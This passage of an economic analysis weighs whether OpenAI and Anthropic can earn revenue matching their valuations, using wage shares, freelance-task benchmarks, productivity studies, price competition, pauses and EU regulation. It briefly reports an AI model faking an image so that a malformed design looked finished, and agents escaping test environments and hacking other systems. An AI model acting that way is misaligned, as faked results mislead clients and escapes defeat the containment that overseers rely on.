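With $22 trillion of wages in 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic would need the following shares to earn $1.76 trillion.

| Share of office work AI does | Value at current wages | Share the two developers must charge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.1 trillion | 158% |
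| 10% | $2.2 trillion | 79% |
| 20% | $4.4 trillion | 40% |
| 40% | $8.9 trillion | 20% |

If the gain is 5%, the requirement is impossible to meet. If it is 10%, customers would keep very little of it, and they would have to share that with Google, Microsoft and the consultants who install the systems. The valuations start to look achievable when the gain is somewhere above 20%.

Employers can pay for AI out of extra sales as well as saved wages. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that gains from AI came mainly through innovation and demand rather than cost cutting. If that continues, existing budgets don't strictly limit what firms can spend on AI. However, a finance department can check a saved salary much more easily than it can tell which sales AI produced, so it may be less willing to keep paying for AI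 that raises sales.

### How much paid work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animations and data analyses. Professionals supplied the client's brief, the files and their own finished work. The agents received the brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

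In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, results released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) showed Fable 5.2 succeeding on 41.3% of projects, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeding on about 21%.

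With a 41.3% success rate, clients would save less than 41.3% of their costs, because they also pay for the failed attempts. The July test allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. A client who spent that much on each AI attempt would also have to pay a freelancer whenever the attempt failed.

| Average cost | $200 project | $633 project |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a freelancer straight away | $200 | $633 |
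| Try AI first, 15.8% success | $318 | $683 |
| Try AI first, 41.3% success | $267 | $522 |

Trying AI first saves money only if the attempt costs less than the freelancer's price multiplied by AI's success rate. Assuming an attempt costs $150, the freelancer's price had to exceed $949 at July's success rate and $363 at November's. In those four months, trying AI first went from losing money on the average project to saving 18%, though it still lost money on a typical small one. Many attempts probably cost less than $150, which would lower the threshold further.

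The client also has to find out which attempts failed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and the actual 3D model was malformed. If a person needs an hour at $50 to check each attempt, checking costs nearly half of the $111 saved on an average project.

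The index doesn't show that AI can do 41% of office work, because it leaves out projects that require conversations with the client, and most office jobs involve many such conversations. It also leaves out work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. On the other hand, it contains relatively little programming and writing, which AI does best and which produce much of the developers' revenue.

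### What buyers have gained so far

Controlled studies have found productivity gains in some jobs and losses in others. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-service agents at one company as the company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and beginners improved the most.

The research organisation METR got the opposite result in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. A follow-up in February 2026 suggested that AI sped programmers up, but with wide margins of error. Many programmers refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, so the follow-up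 probably missed some of the largest gains.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces with official pay data. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time, but the study found no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

Even a 3% gain is enough to justify a basic seat, because it is worth $180 a month for an employee who costs $6,000 a month, nine times the seat's $20 price. Justifying the $1,500 a month that Anthropic's heaviest enterprise users spend would require a gain of 25%. And if the two developers collected 8% of the world's office wages in 2036, AI would have to save employers at least 8% of staff time on average to cover the bill. All three studies mostly tested models much weaker than today's, so they can't show whether AI now delivers gains that large. They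 do show that buyers could get good value from cheap seats without being willing to spend enough to support a trillion-dollar industry.

Surveys find that many businesses have bought AI but few use it deeply. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports a rate of 69% from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The Census Bureau figure is lower partly because it counts all firms equally, regardless of size.

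*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the four-country survey, is more useful for judging returns. More than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Baslandze and colleagues found that US executives perceived larger gains, but the measured gains were smaller than the executives thought, much as with METR's programmers.

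Companies rarely report their savings from AI separately. JPMorgan Chase is one of the few large companies to give a figure. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2025 that the bank spent about $2 billion a year on AI and saved about the same amount. Those figures include older kinds of AI, such as fraud detection.

### The claim that 95% of projects brought no return

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project, claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. This is the most widely quoted figure on buyers' returns. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects, but did not examine company accounts. They counted a tool as a success if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity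 or profit.

The 95% figure applies to custom-built tools, and it overstates how often they fail because it counts organisations that never ran a trial. Out of every 100 organisations, about 60 had considered such a tool, 20 had run a trial, and 5 had put one into use successfully. That is a quarter of those that ran a trial. General assistants such as ChatGPT did far better in the same report, with 50 organisations in every 100 running a trial and 40 putting one into use, although being in use is a weaker test than producing a financial return.

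NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, so it had some interest in concluding that existing tools fell short.

Later surveys are larger but disagree with each other. In October 2025 the Wharton business school reported that about three-quarters of some 800 US business leaders saw a positive return. In January 2026 the consulting firm PwC reported that 56% of 4,454 chief executives had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and only 12% had seen both. PwC asked about two specific results, which is a harder test than a general question about returns. Its survey is the most useful of these because the sample is large and the question is clear, and it suggests that more than half of companies had yet to see a financial benefit by early 2026.

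Spending is another kind of evidence. Anthropic's customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year, and few companies would do that for a product they considered worthless. But a company can also spend more because it hopes for future gains or fears falling behind.

### Productivity across the economy

If AI were already saving employers a lot of work, national productivity figures should eventually show it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, sees signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". He estimates that data-centre construction has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. These gains come from spending on AI, so they don't show whether AI's customers got their money's worth.

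In a July interview with Yicai (第一财经), Furman estimated that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to US productivity since 2019. In an economy of about $34 trillion, that is worth roughly $170 billion a year. Damodaran puts worldwide revenue from AI products and services at about $250 billion a year. If Americans pay half of that, they spend $125 billion to gain $170 billion. The $45 billion difference is a positive return, but a small one after subtracting the cost of installing and supervising the systems.

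Other economists read the same statistics differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, attributes the recent rise in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Imas is more hopeful in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* and thinks revised US data from early 2026 showed the first productivity gains from AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) that there had been no AI miracle, and that US firms were getting less out of the same workers and equipment in 2026.

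Averages can hide large gains at a few firms. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of companies have worked out how to use AI and benefit greatly. Most have barely adopted it, and some have lost productivity for now because they are paying people to experiment. Output often dips before it rises when a new technology arrives, a pattern economists call a J-curve. If AI follows this pattern, today's weak averages are no reason to expect weak demand later.

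Furman expects annual US productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%. After ten years, the US economy would be about 10% larger than without that increase, a gain of around $3.5 trillion a year at the economy's current size. Similar gains abroad would bring the total to perhaps $12 trillion. To earn $1.76 trillion of that, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to collect about 15% of everything AI added to the world economy.

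### Why ability does not fix the price

What a model can do sets the most a customer would pay for it. What the customer actually pays depends on the next best option. The highest price a developer can charge is roughly

rival's price + extra value of the better model

Suppose a model saves an employer $1,000 a month. Without competition, the developer could charge nearly all of that. But if a rival's model saves $900 and costs $100, the employer would be $800 better off using it, so the developer can charge at most $200. The employer keeps most of the savings with either model.

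The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that since the Second World War, innovators in the United States had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations as extra profit. Buyers got most of the rest through lower prices. AI developers may be an exception and keep a larger share, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

### Cheaper rivals

Google's Gemini 4 Neon matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent in November at about half the cost per task, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. The firm ranked it third overall, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If Anthropic had halved all its prices in the third quarter and gained no extra usage, its revenue would have been $8.5 billion, less than its $9.9 billion computing bill.

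Google can pay for a price war out of its advertising profits. In June it cut its AI Plus subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, and it later temporarily halved what developers pay for Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes*.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put more pressure on prices because many companies can compete to host the same one. Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

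Whether the cheaper model is the better buy depends on how much more a success is worth than a failure. Suppose a task costs $10 on Opus and $1 on Ergo. Opus succeeds on 20 more tasks in every 100, so it is worth paying the extra $9 per task if a success is worth over $45 more than a failure. The difference is obviously larger than that for a change to a bank's payment system, but not for renaming a few files.

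A customer can also use both models, sending every task to Ergo and passing only the failures to Opus. It then pays $1 for each task and another $10 for each of the 35% that fail, an average of $4.50 per task. Anthropic's revenue from this customer falls by 65%, even though Anthropic has the better model. The method works best in programming, where automatic tests can catch many failures, and badly for legal advice, where somebody has to read each answer to tell whether it failed.

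### How often customers switch

For now, most businesses stay with the expensive models. Carollo and colleagues cite spending data from the payments company Ramp, in which fewer than 6% of businesses used platforms associated with open models. But open models have gained a lot of ground on services such as OpenRouter, which send each request to the model the customer chooses. These services' users tend to be technically skilled and use AI heavily. Such customers are disproportionately important because a small minority of customers supplies most of Anthropic's revenue.

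Customers seem to upgrade models much more often than they switch suppliers. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers. Over the previous year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, 11% had switched supplier and 23% had changed nothing. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and the survey is old by this industry's standards.

Programmers switched faster in the spring of 2026. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* compares the best model to a fashionable nightclub. Demand for Claude Opus 4.6 was so high that Anthropic tightened its usage limits and performance suffered, and some developers switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Weekly users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, rose from about 1 million in March to 4 million in April.

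But Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, so it can't have lost much business overall. Many programmers probably added Codex and kept Claude, which still weakens Anthropic's control over prices. Forrester also advises companies to consider using several models.

### The case for paying more

The opposing argument is that labour costs so much more than AI that using a cheaper but less capable model raises the total cost. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as Opus 5.5. Suppose an attempt costs $150 with Fable and $50 with Opus, the limits that the Center for AI Safety used for each kind of model in July. If a freelancer does the work whenever the model fails, the average $633 project costs a total of $522 with Fable and $550 with Opus.

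This advantage grows with the size of the project. For a $5,000 project, Fable would save the client about $900 more than Opus. So customers should become less sensitive to token prices if AI takes over large, valuable projects, which is also the scenario in which the developers' valuations would make sense.

Customers' behaviour gives this argument some support. They could save money by using older or open models, yet most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest ones. Anthropic also remained the largest seller while charging more than most of its rivals.

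The weak point is how long a lead lasts. In October 2025 no agent could do more than 2.5% of the index's projects, and by November 2026 two companies had models that could do a fifth of them. A developer that is six months ahead can charge a high price for six months. After that, several models can do the same task, and the price falls towards the cost of computing. To keep charging a high price, the developer has to stay ahead, on work that customers value, for as long as shareholders expect the profits. Customers may well go on paying extra for the best model but switch companies when another developer takes the lead.

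### Pauses and regulation

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse, though it still sells its existing models. Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and said the company would also delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

The cost of a pause depends on whether customers wait. Suppose the pause lasts three months and cuts Anthropic's growth from 7% a month to 3%, starting from October's run rate of $80 billion. The run rate would reach $87 billion instead of $98 billion, and Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion of revenue over the three months. If customers' spending then catches up to where it would have been, Anthropic would lose little more than that. If those customers have moved to a rival for good, Anthropic's revenue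 would be 11% lower every year afterward than it would have been without the pause.

A delay in revenue costs shareholders much less than a permanent loss. Receiving every future payment three months late lowers a company's value by about 2.4% at a discount rate of 10%, or $50 billion for a company worth $2.1 trillion. Permanently losing 11% of revenue would cost over $230 billion, even if margins held up. The danger of a permanent loss comes from rivals that keep releasing models, such as Google, whose Gemini 4 Neon was its fourth in seven weeks.

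Investors don't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose by about 14% in the three days after the announcement. The training delay may even help sales for a few weeks, since it could free some computing for customers while Anthropic is paying high prices for extra capacity.

Anthropic already limits its sales for safety reasons. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that Anthropic approves can use Mythos. A drug company whose requests Fable keeps refusing can apply for access to Mythos, so Anthropic loses some of these sales and only delays others. The limits also help Anthropic avoid the damage that a serious misuse of its model would do to its business with banks and hospitals.

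Regulators can restrict sales without a developer's agreement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to limit a general-purpose model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web. Anthropic has about $54 billion of revenue this year, so its largest possible fine would be about $1.6 billion. Losing the EU market would cost it about $8 billion a year if EU customers supply 15% of its revenue. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

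US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would pause advanced AI development, though Congress has not passed it. If a law like this stopped every developer from training stronger models, no company would fall behind its competitors, and each could save most of what it spends on training. Anthropic might report record profits for a year or two. But open-weight models from countries without the same law would keep improving, and the existing models would have to earn $1.10 trillion a year without getting any better.
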